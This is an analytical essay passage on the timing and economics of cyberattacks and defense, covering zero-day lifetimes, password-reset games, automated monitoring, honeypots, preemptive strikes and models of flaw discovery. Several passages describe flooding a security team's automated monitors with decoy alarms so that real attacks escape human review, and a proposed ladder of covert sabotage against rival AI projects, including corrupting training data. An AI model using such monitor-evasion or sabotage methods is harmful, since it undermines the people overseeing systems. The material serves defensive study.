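Persistence and stealth both make a method more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing. An attacker can wait if the method will still work later if he doesn't use it now, but he has little reason to wait if he can use it repeatedly. He should also be more patient if a few situations matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, an attacker with the method in the middle row should wait for one of the top three stakes instead of the top four.

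If the stakes never change, an attacker should strike at once and keep striking. Axelrod and Iliev think this applies to criminals who sell stolen card numbers, and perhaps to terrorists who only want to cause harm. States have more reason to wait for a crisis.

Axelrod and Iliev's main example of good timing is Stuxnet, a computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, so it could have stopped working at any time. It was also hidden well enough to go undetected for 17 months. In their model, it is best to use such a weapon quickly, and the attackers apparently did.

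Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's sudden halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, after Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat. China supplied 97 percent of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries then began investing in their own mines, so Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a powerful threat on a small dispute. That judgment now looks too harsh, because when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, its customers still depended on it despite fifteen years of warning, and some carmakers had to stop production.

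These cases illustrate the model but don't test it very well. Nobody measured persistence, stealth or stakes beforehand, and an analyst who already knows when an attack happened can usually find reasons the stakes were high.

### What waiting costs the attacker

Waiting is usually risky, even for a small group in hiding. The longer a plot lasts, the more chances the police have to find a weapon or overhear a conversation, and the more chances its members have to talk. If each member has a 2 percent chance per year of betraying the plot, a group of four has an 85 percent chance of keeping its secret for two years, while a group of twenty has only a 45 percent chance. Ukraine's agents took this kind of risk when they spent a year and a half preparing Operation Spiderweb, partly inside Russia.

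An attacker who saves a software flaw for later also risks somebody else finding it and the maker fixing it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND published an analysis of more than 200 zero-days that a private research group had collected. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter of them lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter lasted more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). The risk that an outsider would find a given flaw was 5.7 percent within a year and less than 1 percent within ninety days.

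Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and may not have been typical. Logan Brown, who ran a company that sold zero-days, had a different experience. He told Motherboard in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that zero-days lasted about one year on average and never more than three.

The difference affects whether an attacker should wait. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, 87 percent still work after a year when their average life is 6.9 years, but only 37 percent do when it is one year. Suppose that using a flaw halves its chance of surviving the year. In Axelrod and Iliev's dice example, an attacker should then wait for a three if flaws last RAND's 6.9 years on average, but attack at once if they last Brown's one year. An attack that needs four separate flaws, as Stuxnet did, is harder to save for later, because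 even at RAND's rate there is only a 57 percent chance that all four will still work after a year.

AI may since have shortened these lifetimes, because people who use similar models to search the same program may find the same flaws. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the period in which a maker prepares a fix in secret. Another participant in the discussion had seen little evidence of this (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026). He had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, and nobody had told him that any was a duplicate. Both accounts come from personal experience, and neither gives a rate to compare with RAND's.

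If rediscovery has become more common, Axelrod and Iliev's model implies that attackers should use their exploits sooner and on less important occasions. Defenders who search harder for flaws would then face fewer exploits saved for a crisis, but possibly more attacks in ordinary times. Attackers have also started exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, so defenders have less time to install each fix.

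### Taking back control without seeing the intruder

Some attackers want to keep something, such as a stolen password, for as long as they can. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource. Either can take control at any time, at a fixed cost. Neither sees the other's moves, so the defender learns that an intruder was in control only when he makes a move of his own, such as resetting the password.

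Suppose the defender moves at a regular rate b and the attacker at a slower regular rate a, each starting at a random time. The chance that the attacker moves between two of the defender's moves is a/b. When he does, he arrives halfway through the interval on average and keeps control for the other half. He therefore holds the resource for a share of the time equal to

a/(2b)

If an attacker steals a password every 90 days and the defender resets it every 30, the attacker has the working password one-sixth of the time. Resetting it every 15 days cuts that to one-twelfth.

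The defender can also drive the attacker out altogether. If a break-in costs the attacker as much as k days of control are worth to him, his net gain per day is

a × (1/(2b) − k)

This is negative whenever the defender moves more often than once every 2k days. If a break-in is worth ten days of control, resetting the password slightly more often than every twenty days makes every attack a net loss. But the defender gains from this only if resets are cheap. If each reset cost him as much as a day of control, he would spend about 5 percent of the resource's value on them. If each cost fifteen days, he would spend 75 percent. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems that are cheap to refresh, for example by running them on virtual machines that staff can frequently replace with clean copies.

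A fixed schedule is dangerous if the attacker can learn it. If a company resets its passwords on the first of every month, an intruder who steals one on the second day can use it for almost the whole month. The defender can prevent this by choosing each interval at random, so that the time since the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Random patrols at an airport serve the same purpose.

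Regular resets have a great advantage over guards because they work even if nobody notices the intruder, so they don't depend on a tired person spotting a rare event. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, also builds on the periodic version because that version captures regular defensive checks and persistent attacks. However, the model assumes that harm depends on how long the attacker is in control and ends with a reset. A reset cannot take back a file the attacker has already copied or restore a machine he has destroyed.

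### Monitoring by software

Software can watch for years without getting tired or bored, so automated monitoring should remove much of the attacker's advantage from choosing a quiet hour. But a human guard's lapses come and go, while a program that overlooks an action will overlook it every time. An attacker who finds such an action can use it whenever he likes, so he gains less from choosing the time of an attack and more from choosing the method.

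False alarms are a worse problem for software than for a guard, because software checks far more events. Suppose a program examines a million events a day, of which ten belong to an attack. If it catches 99 percent of those ten and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 percent of the others, it will produce about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about ten are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take ten or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes much the same job in real security teams, where analysts sort through large numbers of alerts, most of them false. These analysts face the problem that Mackworth and Wolfe studied, but at the later stage of reviewing alerts.

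AI can do some of this sorting. If a second program in the example removed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 percent of the real ones, people would have about 60 alarms a day to check, and about one in six would be real. The participant in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* who doubted the duplicates also called AI filtering of software flaw reports easy and extremely effective, but most people who send in those reports are not trying to deceive the filter.

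Intruders try to deceive defenses, and AI makes this cheaper. In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) worry that attackers with AI agents could overwhelm defenders because each additional attempt costs so little. They expect the technology to favor attackers in the short term, although it may later give more people access to good defenses. They base this on relative costs and reported misuse, and did not measure how security teams cope with large numbers of alarms.

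As a rough illustration of a flood, suppose the attacker in the example sets off 9,000 extra alarms that look as serious as the real ones, and the analysts can still check only 1,010. Each real alarm then has about a 10 percent chance of getting a human check. With ten real alarms, there is still about a 65 percent chance that the analysts will check at least one, so the attacker isn't safe. An attack that sets off only one real alarm would get past them about 90 percent of the time.

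A sudden flood also warns the defenders that something is wrong. An attacker could avoid this by repeating floods every few weeks without attacking, as Egypt repeated its exercises, until the defenders came to treat floods as routine. But each flood would give the defenders another chance to trace it back to him.

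## Active defense, preemption and taking the initiative

A defender who waits, however alert, lets the attacker choose when to strike. Clausewitz's counterattack comes after the enemy has struck, but a defender can also act first by deceiving, hunting or disrupting an enemy who is still preparing. These methods range in severity from measures inside the defender's own network to a preemptive attack, which carries a much greater risk of hitting the wrong target or starting a larger fight.

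### Decoys and moving defenses

Decoys make an attacker doubt what he sees. In computing, the usual decoy is a honeypot, a machine or file that looks valuable but has no real use. Nobody has a legitimate reason to access it, so an alarm from a honeypot is much more likely to be real than one from a program that watches ordinary traffic. If a network has 20 real servers and 5 convincing decoys, an intruder who searches 5 machines at random has a 29 percent chance of avoiding every decoy.

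The astronomer Clifford Stoll used bait of this kind at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1987. An intruder was using the laboratory's computers to reach military ones, but he never stayed connected long enough for the telephone companies to trace him. Stoll filled an account with invented documents about missile defense. The intruder stayed connected to read them, and the telephone companies traced him to Hanover, West Germany. He was Markus Hess, who was selling what he found to the Soviet KGB.

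Decoys take work, because staff have to keep them convincing and out of the way of real users. An intruder who learns to recognize them loses very little. Attackers also use decoys. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malware, used against Ukrainian organizations, that hides among harmless code written by AI. One program, LONGSTREAM, contains 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting.

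A defender can also keep changing the system, so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose an attacker needs six days between mapping a network and striking. If the defender rearranges the network every 30 days, the map has an 80 percent chance of still being right when the attacker strikes. Rearranging it every seven days cuts that chance to 14 percent. But each change takes labor and disrupts the work of the defender's own staff. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto 2026) reports a similar idea in military logistics. General Randall Reed, who runs US military transport, warned that predictable supply chains are vulnerable to enemies with AI, and suggested using AI to make them less predictable.

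Changing a system does little to protect it if the attacker can quickly learn the new arrangement. Many operating systems load parts of a program at random positions in memory, so that an attack aimed at a fixed address will usually only crash the program. In 2004 Hovav Shacham and colleagues attacked a web server whose operating system chose among only 65,536 positions. The server kept the same layout after every crash, so they could keep guessing, and they got in after 216 seconds on average. Newer machines have far more positions. Even on the older server, a defender watching for crashes could have stopped the attack, because it caused thousands of them in a few minutes.

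### Hunting for intruders

Threat hunting means searching one's own systems for intruders without waiting for an alarm, so that attackers are no longer safe once they get inside. If hunters search a network every month and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding an intruder, an attacker who needs four months inside has about a 6 percent chance of going undetected that long. The main cost is skilled staff, who will find nothing on most days.

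US Cyber Command, which runs the military's computer operations, also sends teams to hunt for intruders in other countries' networks at those countries' invitation. The Financial Times reported in March 2022 that American soldiers and contractors had found a computer-wiping program in the Ukrainian railways' network and removed it before Russia invaded. Nearly a million people escaped by train in the first ten days of the war. A similar program went unnoticed at the border police, and computers failed at a crossing into Romania while refugees were waiting.

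### Google's disruption of a planned mass attack

In May 2026 Google reported that it had disrupted an attack without touching the attackers' computers. Its Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, had learned that several prominent criminals planned to attack many users of a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The criminals had a zero-day that let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check, because the tool's programmers had written in an exception that wrongly trusted certain requests.

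The attackers' program contained long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These signs gave Google's analysts high confidence that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the program. They did not think the model was Google's own, Gemini.

Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a patch. The attackers lost the element of surprise and could no longer use the flaw on updated machines. This kind of disruption has large advantages for defenders because they don't have to identify the attackers or break into any systems. But a patch also shows other attackers where the flaw was, and it doesn't protect users who fail to install it.

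Google said only that its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals had made mistakes that probably interfered with their plan, so it is unclear how much harm the patch prevented. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, thought there were probably many more AI-built zero-days that nobody had traced.

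### Persistent engagement

The US military works inside its opponents' networks. In a strategy released in March 2018, Cyber Command called its reactive approach "unacceptable" and set out to stop attacks at their origin, according to Defense Daily's *New Cyber Command Strategy Emphasizes Offensive Operations*. The Pentagon calls this "defend forward", which HSToday explains as operating on foreign networks to prevent attacks. Persistent engagement means challenging opponents continually, wherever they operate.

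The scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory. They argue that connected states are in constant contact, so a state that holds back gives the initiative to its rivals. They also expect repeated clashes to teach each side what the other will not tolerate, which should make the contest more stable. U.S. Cyber Command still reasons this way and describes itself as being in "daily contact with malicious cyber actors".

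A few operations have become public. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign. In 2020 it interfered with TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, while Microsoft took legal action against TrickBot's servers. The criminals rebuilt the network and kept operating into 2022. Both operations delayed their targets' work but did not end it.

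Evidence about the overall effect is thin. Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025 (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026), but that figure measures effort, not results. Healey and Snyder, in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), argue that success should appear as fewer or milder attacks by foreign states, and they see no obvious reduction after eight years. This test is sensible but not conclusive, because attacks might have grown even faster without the missions. Their complaint that nobody has set a deadline or a criterion for failure is harder to rebut. Without either, officials can respond to every disappointment by asking for more operations.

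Healey and Snyder also doubt that clashes teach restraint, since each side considers its own moves acceptable and the other's treacherous. According to US intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 US election partly to retaliate for the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and the Olympic doping scandal, both of which he blamed on the United States. One of the steepest drops in hostile activity that Healey and Snyder know of followed political pressure. China sharply reduced its theft of trade secrets after the Obama administration began pressing it on the issue in 2013.

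The record on escalation is somewhat reassuring. If each of 8,000 missions a year had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war between great powers, the chance of such a war would be 55 percent a year, and eight years without one would be extremely unlikely. The risk per mission is therefore probably much lower. Healey and Snyder reply that great powers have been restrained in general, and that cyber operations may become more dangerous as other crises multiply.

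The national cyber strategy that President Trump released on 6 March 2026 continues American policy in the same direction, favoring disrupting opponents before they act. In RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?* (2026), James Lewis calls this a major departure, while Erica Lonergan sees a pattern that began in 2018 and continued under President Biden. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* (2026) supports Lonergan's reading, as do the 2018 documents.

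Capacity may limit how many operations the Pentagon can carry out. Otto reports that Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said in September that commanders were asking for far more operations than her department could supply. Earlier that month, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described plans for a strategy that would emphasize offensive operations and AI. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (2026) warns that the government has meanwhile been losing staff at its civilian cyber agency, which could weaken basic defenses.

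### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two sides that both prefer peace may still attack each other if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Thomas Schelling's example is a homeowner with a gun who meets an armed burglar downstairs. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether such fears could reinforce each other even between rational players.

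The table lists the payoffs from the version of the paper in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| A attacks | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each side does best if nobody attacks. But A has to allow for some probability P that B will attack anyway, through a mistake, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. If A holds back, he can expect (1 − P) − 0.5P. If he attacks, he can expect 0.5(1 − P). Attacking becomes the better choice once P exceeds 0.5. More generally, if a lone attacker gains h and his victim loses h, peace survives only while

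P < 1 − h

When h is 0.9, a 10 percent suspicion that the other side will attack is enough to make a side attack. Both sides may attack even if only one is under suspicion. If B seems likely to attack, A will strike in self-defense, and B, foreseeing this, will strike too. Each then gets 0 when it could have had 1.

Schelling found that if both players calculate, fears about the other side's fears don't make an attack more likely. Either the original suspicion is enough to make one of them attack, or both hold back. Their fears build on each other only if the players are nervous, with each becoming a little more likely to attack as the other looks more frightened. Nervous players may be a better model of a real crisis, since leaders under pressure don't always calculate.

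The remedy is to make surprise attacks less rewarding. If a surprise attack with h = 0.9 works only half the time, it is worth 0.45, and peace can survive suspicions of up to 55 percent. Schelling concluded that a state might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business.

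### How often states have struck first

Preemptive wars are rare. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined wars between states since 1816 and found only three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, 29 percent of 79 major wars since Napoleon's time, but this includes preventive wars as well as preemptive ones, and it ranges from 19 to 33 percent depending on how cases are classified. States seem to attack much more often because they fear a rival's growth than because they expect an attack within days.

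Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that preemptive wars are rare because the losses from fighting usually exceed the benefit of striking first. For example, two equal states might dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose the equivalent of 20 in a war. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning to 60 percent, it can expect 40 from attacking (60 minus 20), so any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 is at least as good for both as striking first. If striking first raises the chance to 75 percent, each side can expect 55 from attacking first. No division of 100 can give both sides that much, so a bargain is impossible.

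Israel came close to this second situation in 1967. In May, Egypt expelled United Nations peacekeepers from the Sinai Peninsula, sent large forces there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, but it could not keep them mobilized for long. On the morning of 5 June, its aircraft bombed Egypt's airfields just after the dawn patrols landed. They destroyed about 300 planes within hours, and Israel won the war in six days.

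An article from the Carnegie Council accepts preemption in principle and describes it as sometimes wise. Israel's 1967 attack is harder to classify as preemption because it is uncertain whether Egypt was about to attack. Egypt had prepared an offensive for late May and called it off. American intelligence judged the Egyptian deployment defensive and expected Israel to win in any case. Menachem Begin, who joined the Israeli government just before the war, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove an attack was coming, and that Israel had decided to attack.

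Israel faced the choice again on 6 October 1973, when its chief of staff asked to bomb Syria a few hours before the war began. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared that the United States would not help a country that appeared to have started the war. Israel suffered the first blow and later received a large American airlift. A defender that strikes preemptively can thus lose the allies that Clausewitz counted among the advantages of defense.

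Prevention relies on a longer forecast than preemption, so it is easier to get wrong. The Carnegie Council article argues that preventive war is almost always a bad choice because leaders can hardly ever know that a war is inevitable. A successful strike may also make the threat worse. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons program.

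### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies the logic of prevention to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it alone might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it. Rivals would consider either outcome a threat to their survival and would sabotage the project before it was finished. Since every state can foresee this, none should try. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

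Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures that a state could take against a rival's AI project. The first is spying, followed by hidden sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply come next, then bombing, then wider hostilities. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also argue that a state could not easily protect its project, because building a data center underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

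They admit that to maintain the standoff, states would have to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that can distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. States would also have to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom threats might not deter.

One objection is that the nuclear comparison is weak. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everybody would notice. With AI, a state would have to attack because of what its spies believe a rival might build, as in a preventive war. Schelling also observed that making an opponent stop something is harder than keeping him from starting it, since whoever makes the threat has to act first. AI development is already under way, so a state would face the harder task of making its rival stop.

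The proposal's use of secrecy also conflicts with its aim of deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues like hidden sabotage because training runs often fail on their own, which gives the saboteur cover. But a government that blames a software bug has not been warned, and deterrence depends on its knowing that rivals are ready to act. The standoff also requires data centers that rival states can penetrate, while another part of the strategy calls for protecting AI models from theft, and a weakness that lets in a foreign agency may let in a criminal group too.

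Finally, sabotage usually only delays a program. Iran installed many more centrifuges in the years after Stuxnet, which the proposal cites as a model. A delay of a few years could still be very valuable if people used it to learn how to control such systems. The early steps of the ladder also give a government an option less drastic than war. But the case for the proposal depends on the saboteur recognizing the right moment and the victim choosing not to retaliate, and nobody has tested either.

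### Wrong targets and the law

Any action outside the defender's own network requires knowing who the attacker is. Hackers often pass their traffic through other people's devices to hide where it comes from. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that APT27, a group linked to China, had used Gemini to help build software that probably manages a network of such devices. The software routed traffic through three devices in a row and supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi units, among other types. A victim who struck back at the last device might disable the internet connection of an uninvolved household.

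Attackers also plant false evidence. The Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their malware resemble North Korea's. Even a defender who identifies the culprit correctly 90 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of hitting at least one wrong party in ten strikes.

Active defense can harm bystanders even when it is aimed at the right target. In 2014 Microsoft got a court order to take over internet addresses belonging to No-IP, a small American company whose service criminals were using to control malware. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but No-IP said millions of innocent users lost their connections.

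The law restrains defenders much more than it restrains criminals. Gareth Mott explains in the RUSI commentary that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to disrupt a computer without authorization, even one that is attacking them. Lewis recalls that the Obama administration found a way to approve such operations, but companies were afraid to use it. The same restrictions would matter for AI systems acting on a defender's behalf.

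On 12 August 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that lets government agencies hire private firms to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. According to SC Media's *Trump allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against criminals* (2026), firms must pass vetting, prove their technical ability every year and post $1 million, which they lose if they violate the contract. They may not carry out operations that cause death or serious injury, or that would count as an armed attack under international law.

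Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution. A $1 million bond is small compared with the damage a firm could do by shutting down a hospital's network by mistake. The program also excludes groups directly linked to foreign governments, so someone has to establish who the hackers are and whom they work for before a firm can act. Some criminal groups work for states and also steal for themselves.

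## When both sides search for weaknesses

Hunting intruders and striking back still leave the attacker free to choose how to attack. A defender who found and fixed every weakness first would take that choice away. But the attacker is searching too, so the result depends on how many of the flaws he finds are already gone.

Take a program with 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability 10 percent, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability f. By the formula for a weakest-link defense, the chance that the attacker holds at least one usable flaw is

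1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − f))^100

The last column of the table covers an attack that needs four flaws, as Stuxnet did, and assumes that any four will do.

| Share the defender fixes | Attacker's usable flaws, on average | Chance he has at least one | Chance he has at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 99% | 74% |
| 90% | 1 | 63% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | under 0.001% |

If an attacker needs only one flaw, fixing half of the flaws barely helps the defender, and even fixing 90 percent leaves the attacker with better than even odds. If he needs four, fixing 90 percent nearly stops him. Searching for flaws therefore works much better when combined with defense in depth than it does alone.

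### More searching helps attackers first

In the table only the defender improves. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, that is 9 when each side finds 10, 25 when each finds 50, 9 again when each finds 90, and none when each finds all 100. Two people who have each searched a little will rarely have found the same flaws, so at first more searching mostly gives the attacker new openings. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, few are left for the attacker to find alone.

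The turning point comes at 50 flaws if the attacker wants as many as possible, but far later if he needs only one. When each side finds each flaw with probability 99 percent, the attacker still has a 63 percent chance of holding a usable one, the same as at 1 percent. At 99.9 percent, his chance falls to 10 percent. Finding a large majority of flaws therefore isn't enough to stop an attacker who needs only one, although Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that tools able to find "significant majorities" of flaws, faster than new ones appear, would decisively favor defense.

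Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of an invasion. A front has ten points, each with room for at most one useful unit of force, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender spreads his force evenly, and the attacker concentrates. When each side has one unit, 0.8 units break through. That number rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, falls to 0.8 with four, and reaches zero with five. The Allies landed in Normandy in 1944 after deceiving the Germans into guarding many possible beaches. They suggest that with much larger armies on both sides, the Germans could have held all of the beaches more comfortably.

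### When a defender can cover everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers an opening stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every opening.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find an opening where he is well ahead.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every opening, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

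The second condition is the hardest to meet, and missile defense probably doesn't meet it. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, 4 percent of the missiles get through. Ten missiles then produce 0.4 hits on average, and a hundred produce four, although the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker unless the ship can surround itself with a wall of interceptors, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought defensive drones had a better chance of forming such a wall, because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they considered even this far from certain.

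### How many flaws there are

Software meets the second condition only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws. Suppose the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender finds and fixes 50. If the program has 50 flaws, the attacker has none left to use. If it has 100, he can expect five of his to remain usable, and if it has 10,000, nearly all ten.

The security engineer Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, gave the best-known version of the pessimistic case. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian has to stop him. The software has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to appear, on average. Paddy can test for 1,000 hours a year and finds about one bug. Brian can test for 10 million hours and finds about 10,000, but the chance that Paddy's bug is among them is only 1 percent. (Anderson printed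 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but his own figures give the lower numbers, which make Brian's position worse.)

Anderson considered three possibilities that might help Brian. Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy needs only 100 helpers to find one a year. A single change, such as a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine code), might remove a large share of the flaws at once. Or engineers could make the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make work harder for the developers whom software companies want to attract.

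Evidence can help show whether real programs resemble this one. If the pool of flaws is small, finding them should become harder as searchers use it up. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this effect in a public database of flaws reported from 1997 to 2002. When flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000 were grouped by year, only those from 1999 showed a clear fall in the rate of discovery. Combining all the years, which exaggerates any decline, gave a half-life of about 2.5 years. Rescorla could not rule out that there was no decline.

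From this Rescorla drew the uncomfortable conclusion that publishing a flaw, even with a patch, might do more harm than good. Let p be the chance that a criminal would otherwise rediscover it, C₁ the cost of attacks while only a few people know about it, and C₂ the cost of attacks after publication. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C₁ + C₂) > C₂

If the secret attacks would cost a quarter as much as the public ones, p has to be above 80 percent. This assumes patching is slow. If nearly everyone installed the patch before criminals could study it, C₂ would be close to zero and publishing would almost always be right.

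Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that flaws in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, became scarcer over time. A later analysis with more data, by Ozment and Stuart Schechter, confirmed the decline but found that it began later and was slower than he had first estimated. This makes an endless supply of flaws less likely, at least in old code that people keep auditing. But the evidence is about twenty years old. The undiscovered flaws' half-life of several years also depends on how fast people searched, as well as how many flaws there were, so faster searchers could find the same flaws much sooner.

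### Whether both sides find the same flaws

Anderson and Rescorla both assumed that different people find different flaws. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, a critic replied that, in his long experience, different people find the same flaws. Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

The defender benefits a great deal when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are easy to find and 50 are hard. The attacker finds 19 percent of the easy ones and 1 percent of the hard ones, and the defender fixes 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. On average, the attacker still finds 10 percent of all flaws and the defender still fixes half, as in the table's first row. But the attacker can now expect 1.4 usable flaws instead of five, and the chance of having at least one falls from 99 to 76 percent.

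Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would favor defenders. People who use language models to find flaws still disagree about how often this happens. The advantage also requires the defender to have tools as good as the attacker's. If the defender's tools can't find ten of the 100 flaws, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each of those ten, he has a 65 percent chance of finding a usable flaw even if the defender fixes the other ninety.

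### New flaws and limited repair

The argument so far applies to a program that stays the same while both sides search it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that real systems change. New features, suppliers' updates and even security fixes can introduce flaws.

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models a pool of undiscovered flaws, U, that keeps refilling, and a backlog, B, of known flaws waiting for repair:

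dU/dt = η − kλU − χ

dB/dt = akλU − min(B, μ)

New flaws appear at the rate η, searchers normally find a share λ of the pool per month, and AI speeds up their search by a factor of k. Redesigns and retired machines remove flaws at the rate χ before anyone finds them. A fraction, a, of the discovered flaws needs repair, and the staff can repair μ a month. The backlog stays under control only if, over the long run, fewer flaws join it than the staff can repair.

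For example, suppose ten new flaws appear each month, searchers find 1 percent of the undiscovered flaws each month, and every flaw they find needs repair. Leaving redesigns aside, the pool of undiscovered flaws settles at 1,000, and searchers find ten a month. A staff that can repair 15 a month keeps up easily. If AI then makes the search ten times as fast, searchers find about 100 flaws in the first month, and the repair backlog grows for more than two years, to about 700. Eventually the pool shrinks to 100 and discoveries return to ten a month, because searchers can't keep finding flaws faster than programmers create them. But clearing the backlog takes about fifteen years. With a capacity of 30 repairs a month, it takes less than four.

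In this example, the total number of unrepaired flaws falls from the start, because the staff now repairs 15 a month while only 10 new ones appear. Faghani still finds that faster discovery raises the risk, because in the model only the known flaws in the backlog are dangerous. This assumption is realistic if attackers learn of flaws through leaks, public reports or unfinished patches. It is much less realistic if they have the same AI tools and can search for flaws themselves, since leaving a flaw undiscovered then gives no protection.

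Faghani also simulated networks of 260 connected machines, in which an intruder can spread from one to another. With discovery eight times as fast and a few highly connected machines at the center, doubling the repair capacity brought the risk score to 0.657, weakening the connections by 60 percent brought it to 0.828, and doing both brought it to 0.623. Faster repair therefore reduced risk more than separating machines did, although the paper's summary suggests that separation can work better in such networks. The inputs were invented, so neither ranking should guide a real company's budget.

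### Attackers who gather around a flaw

A flaw that stays open for a long time may attract more and more attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race. New flaws appear at rate γ. The defender discovers each one at rate δ and adds it to a queue, where staff can patch flaws at rate μ. Because new flaws keep joining the queue, how quickly a flaw is patched once it is there depends only on the spare capacity, μ − γ. Each attacker draws in others at rate λ, and uses the flaw once and leaves at rate θ, so the number of attackers grows at rate λ − θ.

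The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

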